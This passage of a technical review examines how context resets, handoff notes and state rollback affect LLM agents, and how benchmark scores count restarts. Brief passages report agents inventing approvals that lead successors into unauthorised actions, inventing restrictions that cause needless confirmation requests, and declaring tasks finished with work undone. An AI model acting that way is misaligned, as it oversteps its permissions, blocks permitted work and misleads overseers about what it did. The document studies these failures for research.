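A context reset changes the context $c$ but not the world $w$, so its effect depends on which of the two is faulty. In the table, a history is faulty if it contains something that would mislead the agent. A truthful record of a mistake counts as clean. A world is faulty if it contains damage the agent could still repair.

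| | World clean | World faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **History clean** | Clearing only loses findings that the agent must collect again. | Clearing removes the record of what went wrong and leaves the damage. |
| **History faulty** | Clearing removes the false belief and can free the agent, as in the port example. | Clearing removes the false belief, but the fresh agent may build on what the belief produced. |

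A history that looks clean will still mislead the agent about the world if a summary leaves out a mistake that is still in the files or presents the faulty step as a success. A false persistent note also makes a cleared history faulty again.

### Clearing when the world is intact

Search tasks belong in the left-hand column. *When History Is Multimodal* (Su, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of shortening a search agent's context, using Gemini 3.5 Flash. One control, Discard-All, comes close to a context reset. Whenever the context reached 64,000 tokens, the harness kept only the task and the most recent turns.

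On 700 questions from four text-based search benchmarks, the agent got 73.7% right with Discard-All and 69.0% when it kept its whole history. Summaries gave 73.1%, and the best method, which turned the old history into images of text, gave 74.2%. Most of Discard-All's gain came from the English version of BrowseComp, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 71.3%. On two of the other benchmarks, accuracy changed by a point or less.

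Su and colleagues suggest that each deletion starts a new attempt within the same run. If $q_j$ is the chance that attempt $j$ fails when all the earlier ones have failed, then

$$P(\text{success within } K \text{ attempts}) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{K} q_j.$$

If three attempts each fail 60% of the time, at least one would succeed 78% of the time. Unlike Yang's restart model, this formula gives each attempt its own chance of failure, so it can describe a hard question, for which every $q_j$ is close to 1. But it holds for any series of attempts, so it isn't evidence that the old history was harmful. Su and colleagues call their explanation plausible and don't claim to have established the cause.

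Discarding the history also loses evidence that the agent needs to combine. For example, a question might ask for a person who meets two conditions. If the agent lists the candidates for one condition before a deletion and for the other after it, it can no longer compare the lists. In a separate test on 100 BrowseComp questions, the agent made about 100 model calls per question with only its recent turns and 79 when it also had images of its older history. Accuracy was similar (62.9% and 64.0%), so the agent probably used most of the extra calls to repeat old searches. On two benchmarks that require the agent to find and inspect pictures, Discard-All scored 2.6 and 1.5 points below keeping the full history, though gaps that small could be noise.

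### A corrected record over an uncorrected world

Pakhomov and colleagues' experiments, which cover the right-hand column, used AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by querying tools to find the right item for each square. Mistakes often stay in the grid unnoticed. The agent declared the task complete in 1,074 of the 1,350 runs they drew on, and in 393 of those the grid held a wrong item that the agent had entered and the tool had accepted.

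The 319 frozen worlds described earlier come from these runs, stopped about two-thirds of the way through. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took over each one from four versions of the record, with up to 24 steps each time:

- *Original*: the record as it was, including the wrong entry.
- *Falsified*: the same record, except that the agent's call now shows the correct item, which the grid doesn't contain.
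- *Truthful note*: the original record plus a message that names the wrong entry, gives the correct item and adds that the wrong one is still in place.
- *Neutral note*: the original record plus a message of the same length with no information about the task.

The score is the share of the next few unfinished squares that held the right item at the end.

| Record | Squares right |
|---|---|
| Original | 50.1% |
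| Original with neutral note | 50.6% |
| Original with truthful note | 65.8% |
| Falsified | 43.7% |

The falsified record resembles what a careless compaction could produce, an account of finished work that hides the mistake. It lowered the score by 6.4 points compared with leaving the record unchanged (95% interval 4.0 to 8.9). An agent that only copied the values it could see should have done better with this record, because the record contained the correct item.

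One possible explanation is that the agent uses the record as a map of the remaining work and doesn't return to a square that looks finished. That fits the loss on the square in question. But the other squares accounted for more of the total loss, 4.1 points against 2.3, and the researchers have no mechanism for this. (There were also more of those squares.)

The truthful note helped mainly because it supplied the answer. In a further experiment, a note that flagged the wrong entry without giving the correct item did no better than a neutral note, within the margin of error. A note with only the correct item scored 11.7 points higher than the original record, compared with 16.5 for the full note. The correct items came from the benchmark's answer key, which a harness in real use doesn't have. A handoff note that identifies a mistake without including the correction may therefore help little.

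The difference in results between the note and the falsified record may also have causes other than truthfulness. The note is a user message at the end of the record, while the falsified entry is one of the agent's own calls in the middle. The researchers did not test a false note or a truthful correction made in place, and they would need both to separate the effect of truthfulness from the effects of position and apparent author.

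### Repairing the record, the world or both

In a follow-up with the same 319 states and the same two models, Pakhomov and colleagues also corrected the grid in some conditions. The table shows the change in score compared with repairing nothing.

| | Grid still wrong | Grid corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Original record | 0 | +3.1 points |
| Record rewritten to show the correct item | −5.5 points | +1.4 points |

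Rewriting the record while leaving the grid wrong gave the worst result. With the grid corrected, the rewritten record scored 1.6 points below the original, which is within the noise, but the models differed. For Claude Sonnet 5, rewriting the record lowered the score only when the grid was still wrong. GPT-5.5 lost about as much from the rewrite with a corrected grid (5.5 points) as with a wrong one (6.0). Since the rewritten record matched the corrected grid, a mismatch between the two can't explain GPT-5.5's loss.

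The mismatch mattered much more in AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. There the researchers froze 65 runs just after the agent's first successful change to an app's database, such as saving a draft email. They either kept the app's real confirmation or replaced it with an error message stating that no data had changed. Independently, they set the database to how it was before or after the change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from all four combinations, 1,040 times in total.

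| Message in the record | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% of tasks solved | 48.8% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

When the message was true, the agents solved 45.4% and 48.8% of the tasks, so whether the change had gone through made little difference. A false success message lowered the solve rate by 17 points, and a false failure message lowered it by 10.

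The agents' later actions show how this happened. In 40 of the 65 runs, the original change added a new entry to the database. After a false failure message, Claude Sonnet 5 added an exact duplicate in 51% of its continuations of those runs, compared with 4% after a true success message. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 19% and 11%, too close to tell apart. After a false success message, each model added the missing entry in only about 55% of its continuations.

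Six more models continued from the same frozen runs, making eight in all. For seven of the eight, the value of a success message clearly depended on whether the change was actually in the database. The exception was GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, which repeated the original request in more than half of its continuations regardless of the message or the state of the database.

These mismatches were artificial, since all 72 successful writes in the source runs had taken effect, and the study doesn't estimate how often such mismatches arise in use. The two messages differed in content as well as in truth, because only the failure message included a claim about the data. This difference may account for some of the duplicates.

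None of these edits cleared a whole context. An agent that restarts from the bare prompt has no message about the earlier change, and the prompt still includes the request for that change. It is like an agent with a false failure message, but less badly misled, because its context contains no false report that the change failed. It can avoid a duplicate email by checking the drafts folder before writing.

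### Resetting the world and keeping the history

In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) reset part of the world and left the agent's context alone. The benchmark has 68 long data analyses, each with about 33 consecutive user requests. The agent answers by writing Python in a notebook that stays open, so its code can use tables and variables from earlier requests. A later request may change a definition or return to an old one.

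Mistakes accumulate in this setting. Averaged over five models, accuracy fell by nearly 47 points from the first tenth of a task to the last. The most common error specific to long tasks was handling the current request correctly but starting from a wrong intermediate result.

To see whether a fresh start would help, Xu and colleagues restarted the notebook's code environment once during each run of GPT-5.4. This deleted the variables and intermediate tables but left the earlier requests, code and answers in the context. They then compared accuracy on the remaining requests with that of an uninterrupted run on the same requests. The restart raised accuracy slightly where the uninterrupted run had got less than 70% of these requests right, and lowered it substantially where that run had got more than 70% right.

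They conclude that a restart clears faulty variables and forces the model to rebuild them from the conversation, but destroys useful work when the variables were sound. Chance would produce a weaker version of the same pattern, since tasks picked for a low score tend to score higher on a second run and those picked for a high score tend to score lower. This effect is probably small here, because GPT-5.4's average over all the tasks varied by only 0.8 points between runs. That suggests a single task's score varies by about 7 points, far less than the differences between tasks. Luck could explain the slight gains but is unlikely to explain the substantial losses.

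This kind of restart can repair something only if the conversation has the correct information about it. If the agent wrote down a wrong definition at the tenth request, it will use that definition to rebuild the same wrong table.

### Taking over a half-finished job

Some changes can't be reset. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The user has confirmed which invoice to pay and the payment has gone through, but the receipt is unsent when another model takes over. The new model will pay twice if it restarts the task, and the receipt will never go out if it sees the payment and declares the job finished. Deng and colleagues call such a point a *commitment frontier*, where some of the work is fixed and some still has to be done.

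The user's choice of invoice matters even before the payment, when it exists only in the conversation. If the harness clears the context then, the new agent can't recover that choice by inspecting the world.

In their method, the harness writes a kind of handoff note, called a contract, from the request, the conversation and the receipts that the tools returned. The contract lists what is settled and what remains to be done. The harness fixes this list before the new model proposes anything, so the model can't drop a task by failing to mention it. The new model then plans all the remaining steps, on a copy of the environment where possible. The harness checks the whole plan against the list before it allows any change, and accepts the job as finished only when real receipts cover every item.

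In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 mini started tasks from five benchmarks and GPT-5.5 took over at a commitment frontier:

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini alone | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.5 takes over directly | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.5 takes over with the contract | 62.1% |
| Contract and complete plan | 65.4% |
| Contract, complete plan and checks | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone from the start | 69.6% |

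The stronger model did barely better than the weaker one when it simply took over. These averages include tasks that the weaker model finished before any handover, so they understate what a good handover can add. The comparison doesn't include a restart from the half-finished world. When GPT-5.5 worked alone, it started in a clean environment, which isn't possible after a real payment has gone through.

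An incomplete contract can pass an error on to the next agent. Deng and colleagues checked the contracts against the benchmarks' answers and found that the contracts included 62 of the 68 changes the tasks required. The requests implied the other six without naming them. Later checks stopped four of the runs with missing changes, and in the other two the agent declared success with work undone.

### Restoring both halves from the same point

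If a harness saves the context and the world together as a run proceeds, it can return both to the same step. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Belayer*, built such a system for training runs, in which a machine failure can destroy an agent's sandbox partway through a task. Each saved point has three parts,

$$P_k = (L_k, F_k, R_k),$$

where $L_k$ is the logged context after action $k$, $F_k$ is the file system and $R_k$ is the state of the running programs. All three must come from the same completed action, which Zhou and colleagues call *prefix consistency*. The system can save a point while the model is generating its next response, because the agent issues no commands during that time.

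Ordinary tools save only some of these parts. A log of the run saves only the context. Version control saves committed source files, but not installed packages or running programs. A snapshot of the file system also leaves out running programs, and a checkpoint of those programs does not include the files.

The AppWorld results suggest what happens when a harness restores only the database or only the context. If it rolls back the database but not the context, the agent still has a success message for a change that no longer exists, which was the worst of the four combinations. If it rewinds the context past a completed change but doesn't roll back the database, the agent is likely to make the change again.

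A fault in the system running the agent can also directly give the model a false belief. In one test, Zhou and colleagues injected an out-of-memory error, which the model received as ordinary output. The model treated it as a memory problem in the task, changed its next action to address it and did not fix the real bug. Restoring both the history and the environment to the last good step removes the error message and any damage.

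Restoring both the context and the files works less well when the agent itself made the mistake. If the harness returns both to step 11 in the port example, the model may well write the false sentence again, just as Gumaan's agent repeated its failed calls after the harness deleted them.

*Planarian* deals with this by storing knowledge about past attempts separately from the state it restores. Its saved points, called *statepoints*, cover the sandbox's files and running programs and the agent's changes to remote services. Each also describes that state and how earlier attempts from there turned out. After a rollback, the harness appends this description to the context, so the agent learns which state it is in and what has already failed. In the game Mario, an agent that could retry from statepoints scored 15 times as much as one without them, but that gain comes from being able to retry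 and doesn't show how much the appended description helped.

Remote services are the hardest to restore, because the harness can't copy them. Suppose an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring only the local files would remove the report but leave the corrections in place. *Planarian* stores an undo action for each supported remote change, for example by saving the original rows before an update. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring sandboxes that block all external writes. Some changes can't be undone, such as the sent emails and settled payments that Zhai and colleagues discuss. If a harness rewinds past one, it has to tell the agent that the change happened.

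## Does a fresh restart count as recovery?

Suppose the port agent had a limit of 100 steps instead of 52. After step 52, someone clears its context, and a fresh run on the same files passes the test at step 55. The task is done, but people can reasonably disagree about whether the agent recovered. The answer matters for benchmarks because a harness that clears the context often enough can raise a score without changing the model.

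### Three views

On the *replacement view*, the stuck run never recovered and a new run succeeded in its place. The best argument for this view is that a restart doesn't fix the original fault. If the harness restored the old context, the agent would go back to looking for firewall rules, and its chance of success would be as low as before. Someone who wants to leave an agent alone overnight needs to know whether it can find its own mistakes, and a successful restart doesn't show that. The definition of a context dead end also gives the view some support, because if supplying a better context always counted as the agent's recovery, every context dead end would be recoverable by definition.

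*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) comes closest to a direct test, though it studies conversations in which a user presses a false claim on a model, so it offers little evidence about agents with tools. It tested repairs on 14 pairs of a model and a dataset. With the old conversation in place, an instruction to reset restored normal behaviour in 2 pairs, withdrawing the false claim did so in 2, and asking the model to check the facts did so in 3. Deleting or truncating the history worked in all 14. "Reset" in the title means an instruction inside the old conversation, so the result is not evidence against clearing the history. It does show that success with the history in place is a very different measure from success without it.

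On the *move view*, the context is only data, so clearing it is a move like any other. The model's weights don't change, so the "old agent" and the "new agent" are one policy reading two inputs, and the line between two runs is a logging convention. A programmer who throws away a page of wrong notes and starts on a clean sheet has surely recovered. In *Context as a Tool* (2025), a coding agent chooses its context-management tool the same way it chooses to edit a file or run a command. The formula for $R_\pi(w,c)$ treats such a call as one more action, after which the harness builds a short context. An agent that will probably make this call has a good chance of success from its old context, so it was never in a dead end.

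On the *boundary view*, the answer depends on whether "the agent" means the model alone, the model with its harness, or both with their human operator. The view's main strength is that it accommodates people's different reasons for asking about recovery. A laboratory training a model wants to know what the model does unaided. A company that buys a coding tool gets the harness with it. A manager deciding how many agents one person can supervise has to count that person's interventions. The formula for $R_\pi$ treats the model and harness together as the agent, because the harness builds each new context. By that measure, an agent is not in a dead end if its harness will reset the context at step 52, but it is in one if it can only wait for a user to open a new session.

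The agent's boundary can be hard to place. In *CTXAgent* (2026), the model decides when to cut its history and writes the summary itself, but the harness adds a one-line hint after every 25 batches of tool calls or 20,000 new tokens. *ARC* (2026) has a context manager that is trained separately from the choice of actions, and whether that manager belongs to "the model" is partly a matter of taste. The boundary view also makes it easy to count more components as part of the agent after seeing the result. Zhang and Liu require the rules for recovery to be declared before evaluation, and the boundary needs to be declared then too.

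### Five ways the port example could end

The five endings below all start from step 52 and lead to a passing test. They differ in what information carries over into the successful steps and in who had to act.

| Ending | Text that carries over | State of the world | Who notices the problem | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent corrects itself in the same context | Everything, including the false sentence | As the agent left it | The model | 3 steps, each with a long input |
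| The agent calls a clear-context tool | The task and the model's own note | As the agent left it | The model | 1 call and 3 steps, if the note is sound |
| The harness resets on a rule | The task and perhaps a summary | As the agent left it | A rule | 3 steps, plus work lost when the rule interrupts healthy runs |
| A user opens a new session | What the user types, plus saved notes | As the agent left it | The user | 3 steps and the user's time |
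| Someone reruns the whole task on restored files | The task | As at step 1, except for effects outside the sandbox | Whoever reads the failed result | The whole task again |

The views score the endings as follows:

| Ending | Replacement view | Move view | Boundary: model | Boundary: model and harness | Boundary: with operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same context | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
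| Clear-context tool | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harness rule | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| New session | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Full rerun | No | No | No | If the harness starts it | Yes |

On every view, an agent that corrects itself in the same context has recovered, but such corrections seem to be uncommon once an agent is badly stuck. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 failed runs on long engineering tasks in which the agent had submitted its work five times in a row and failed the same requirement each time. New continuations started from copies of the context and files, with a prompt that pointed out the repeated failure and asked for a different approach. Four of the 50 succeeded. When the agent could also return to an earlier checkpoint, 15 succeeded. The four that succeeded without this option still had help, because the prompt told them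 that something was wrong.

A clear-context tool is awkward for the replacement view, because the decision to clear came from the stuck context. Even if the new run did the work, the old run made the diagnosis, so the two share the credit. *OptiMAS* (2026) has such a tool. The agent writes a progress report and a list of remaining tasks, and the harness clears the conversation and starts again from them. The total step count carries over, so an agent can't go on clearing its context forever.

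Harness rules for restarting an agent often depend only on the length of its context. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a medical search agent that loses all its tool-call records once its context passes a threshold, then restarts from the question with its remaining tool budget. The paper argues that an overflowing context is often a sign of a poor early search plan. That may be right, but the rule would also restart a long run that was going well, and it might never restart the port agent, whose 52 steps were mostly short.

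Documentation for coding tools commonly tells users to clear the context themselves. Roo Code's *Context Poisoning* advises users to "treat that session as disposable" and warns that corrective prompts help only briefly. IBM's *Context poisoning*, written for its coding assistant Bob, recommends starting a new task, which clears the messages but keeps the rules and project files on disk. Both pages come from vendors and contain no measurements, so they are evidence only of practice. In the port example, a new session would leave the forwarding program running, and the next agent would still receive a false line in a rules file.

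*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes rerunning the whole task as safe but wasteful. Its example of a scheduling assistant suggests that a rerun isn't always safe. If the assistant has already sent calendar invitations for the wrong time, a rerun sends a second set and can't recall the first. A rerun also discards sound work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Zhuang and colleagues' agent solved 78.7% of tasks when it continued after a failed check, 70.8% when each failure sent it back to the original files with notes on earlier attempts, and 83.1% when it could choose its own checkpoint. Reruns also sometimes repeat the original mistake.

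### Whether a context can always be rolled back

The move view relies on Zhai and colleagues' claim that a context can always be rolled back because it can always be cut short. But being able to cut is not enough, because their own algorithm also has to decide whether and where to cut. When the user changes the request, the algorithm searches the record for the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and has effects nobody can exactly undo. It cuts the context just before that action, or cuts nothing if it finds no such action.

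Suppose a user told the port agent at step 52 that the sandbox blocks no ports. The agent had only read things and made reversible changes, so the algorithm would keep all 52 steps, including the false sentence from step 12. If the agent had also emailed the administrator at step 45, the algorithm would cut back to step 44, which would still keep that sentence. The rule isn't designed to find a false thought, which has no effect on the world when the model writes it.

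Someone has to notice the fault before choosing where to cut. Yang and colleagues leave out failures that raise no error, and Zhuang and colleagues rely on an outside check that tells the agent which requirement it has missed. Without such help, an agent has to judge whether its context is contaminated by reading that same context. The port agent would find little in its record to make it suspect a fault. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that when models were simply given a summarising tool, some called it at unhelpful moments and others hardly ever called it. The remedy was to have the harness give the model a short set of criteria at regular intervals.

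In *Traverse*, Ma, Aster and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent to decide for itself when to clear its context. They started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 2026 model with 35 billion parameters, trained it on a stronger model's runs, and then used reinforcement learning. When the agent calls a tool named Seal Memory, it writes a summary to a fixed template, and its next context holds only the question and that summary. On 185 BrowseComp questions it averaged 65.2% correct, compared with 55.0% when the harness summarised automatically once the context window was 90% full. The median turn at which the context was first cleared was 67 for the trained agent and 217 for the automatic version.

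This is the best available evidence that a model can learn to clear its own context usefully, but some of the gain probably comes from searching for longer. The self-clearing agent took an average of 218 turns per question, while the other took 112. The training was also sensitive to which segments of a run were rewarded. When the researchers rewarded every segment of a successful run, the score fell from 60.4% before reinforcement learning to 51.7%, and the agent almost stopped calling the tool and ran out of context instead. Rewarding only the segment after the last clearing produced the 65.2% score.

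Their explanation bears on the dispute. A run may succeed only because its last clearing removed misleading evidence, and a reward for the whole run then also rewards the steps that misled it. For assigning credit during training, at least, it helped to treat the final segment as a separate attempt, much as the replacement view would. (Giving every run equal weight, however many segments it had, recovered only part of the loss, with a score of 57.8%.)

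Cutting the context in the wrong place may achieve little, even after someone has noticed the fault. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, removing some of the turns in which the user pressed the false claim helped, but the models returned to normal only when all of those turns were removed. Zhang and Liu distinguish the newest saved state from the newest one that the evidence supports. For the port agent, the newest supported context ends with the output of step 12, before the model's remark about the sandbox. Finding that point requires checking each remark against what the agent had observed.

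Cutting the context can also do harm when the files stay as they are. On their own benchmark of 82 engineering tasks, Zhuang and colleagues removed one part of their method at a time, using GPT-5.4:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |
| Context, files and a note about the failed attempt | 87.8% |
| Context and note, files left as they were | 43.9% |
| Files and note, context left as it was | 65.9% |
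| Context and files, no note | 51.2% |

In these tasks the context could be rewound every time, but rewinding it without the files was worse than never rewinding. Rewinding both without a note was also worse than never rewinding, presumably because the agent repeated what had failed.

### The note that carries the fault

The stuck model often writes the note for the run that replaces it, and *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) traces much of the loss at handoffs to this. The model writes down its conclusions and leaves out observations whose importance it hasn't understood. The port agent doesn't know that the service's log matters, so it wouldn't think to mention that nobody has read it. The losses grow when each note builds on the previous one. The paper recommends keeping the raw record outside the context, where it takes up storage but no context, and giving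 it to whoever writes the next summary. Giving the writer more elaborate instructions did not make up for a missing record.

A note can also add something that was never true. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked for permissions and restrictions that models had invented while summarising their own work on simulated office and coding tasks. The main models were Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, two small open models from 2025. In fresh test runs, 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 2.4% of gpt-oss-20b's contained an invented restriction, and 0.1% and 1.3% contained an invented approval. Two AI readers judged only the summaries that a rule had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. If each summary carried an independent 2.4% risk, the chance of at least one invented restriction in 20 summaries would be about 38%.

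To test whether the next agent acted on such sentences, Chu restored the environment to the moment of the summary and replaced the sentences with neutral filler. Replacing invented approvals reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, though Chu pooled these runs only after seeing the results. Replacing invented restrictions had no clear effect in the planned test. The next agent asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 with the filler.

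One case suggests that deleting a false sentence may not be enough. An agent tried to publish to the wrong target, and the system refused. The agent's summary wrongly said that publishing needed approval. The next agent asked for confirmation in all four reruns with that summary, and in all four with the false sentences deleted. It stopped asking only when the summary stated that publishing to the right target needed no approval. Similarly, a note for the port agent may have to say explicitly that nothing is known to block the port.

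Leaving out the note can make the new agent redo work. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), coding agents that took over with only the repository repeated tests and had to work out again what their predecessor intended. Some agents did worse with notes because they trusted the predecessor's interpretation too much. The harm was small, but it is a reason to check a note against the files before acting on it.

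### What a benchmark score includes

Search benchmarks already count resets, usually without calling them retries. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSwing*, tested a strict form of the Discard-All reset, which keeps only the question. One run may then contain several attempts, but they report the result as Pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single run. On 200 BrowseComp questions, with at most 400 turns for each run that used resets, the scores were:

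| Model | Whole history kept | Discard-All |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B | 48.0% | 58.0% |

All three models date from 2025. Feng and colleagues explain the gain by splitting the score into the chance that the agent finishes with an answer and the chance that a finished answer is right. Agents with their whole history finished more often but were less reliable when they did. With invented numbers, suppose such an agent finishes 85% of the time and half its answers are right, for a score of 43%. If a short attempt finishes only 30% of the time, but the agent gets four of them, it finishes in $1 - 0.7^4 = 76\%$ of cases. If 70% of those answers are right, the score is 53%. (The calculation treats the attempts as independent, which flatters resets on hard questions.)

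If a restart counts as a move within one attempt, 50.5% is the true Pass@1 of GPT-OSS-120B in that harness. If it replaces the attempt with a new one, 50.5% is the score of several attempts and should be compared with other multi-attempt scores. Published headline scores rarely make clear which way restarts were counted. *GLM-5* (2026) reports 75.9 on BrowseComp with a harness that trims old results and, past a length limit, discards the tool-call history and restarts. Ma and colleagues report 72.83 with an agent that clears its own context and a harness that applies a Discard-All reset when the context runs out.

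Subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for this, because the gain varies by benchmark. On *LoHoSearch* (2026), a harder search benchmark than BrowseComp, resets combined with a check on the final answer raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 6.8 points, to 16.82%. The same strategies added 14.03 points on BrowseComp.

Time limits raise the same question. Su and colleagues let a run that exceeds its budget resume from its existing context up to five times before they score it, while Feng and colleagues count such a run as a failure. Each rule allows a fair comparison of methods within its own study, but scores from the two studies aren't comparable.

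### A worked example with 100 runs

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks. The testers decide in advance that a run counts as stalled when its test result hasn't changed for 40 steps. They save every stalled run and continue it in three ways. All numbers are invented.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without stalling | 50 | 62 |
| Stalled | 50 | 38 |
| Stalled, then solved in the same context | 4 | 8 |
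| Stalled, then solved after the harness cleared the context and kept the files | 20 | 12 |
| Stalled, then solved in a rerun from the original files | 25 | 13 |
| **Total in the same context** | **54** | **70** |
| **Total with harness resets** | **70** | **74** |
| **Total with reruns** | **75** | **75** |

If the benchmark allows reruns, the agents tie. If A's developers use resets and B's do not, both report 70%. Without resets, however, B solves 16 more tasks. A has more to gain from a good harness, and B is the safer choice when nobody can restore the files, but a single score doesn't show either difference.

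The totals also don't show how many runs the reset spoiled. Suppose only one of A's four stalled runs that succeeded in the old context also succeeded after the reset. The reset then rescued 19 runs and spoiled 3, for a net gain of 16. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) compares pairs of runs to separate these two groups, but for a milder intervention in which the harness refreshes an outdated observation. Single pairs are noisy evidence. When Zhuang and colleagues repeated each combination of task, strategy and model three times, all three runs had the same outcome in only 74.7% of cases. Some of the 19 rescues and 3 losses would therefore be due to chance.

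A benchmark report should therefore give the three totals separately and state who triggered each reset. Agents that clear their own context should have a separate row, because the model decided to reset and wrote the note. Steps and tokens from abandoned attempts should count towards the budget, or a harness could raise its score with unlimited restarts. The trigger must not depend on the answer key. In a search task, for example, a harness that resets only after wrong answers gives the agent information that no real user would have. The report should also list any effects that a rerun could not undo.

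Scores from reruns should also be reported with the number of tries. Bang and colleagues use a measure called Success@K, which counts a task as solved if at least one of $K$ continuations from the same recovered state succeeds. It works well for their purpose, which is to show how much ability a recovery brings out, but it overestimates how often a user will see the agent succeed. If each continuation has a 20% chance of success, the same agent scores 20% on Success@1, 49% on Success@3 and 89% on Success@10.
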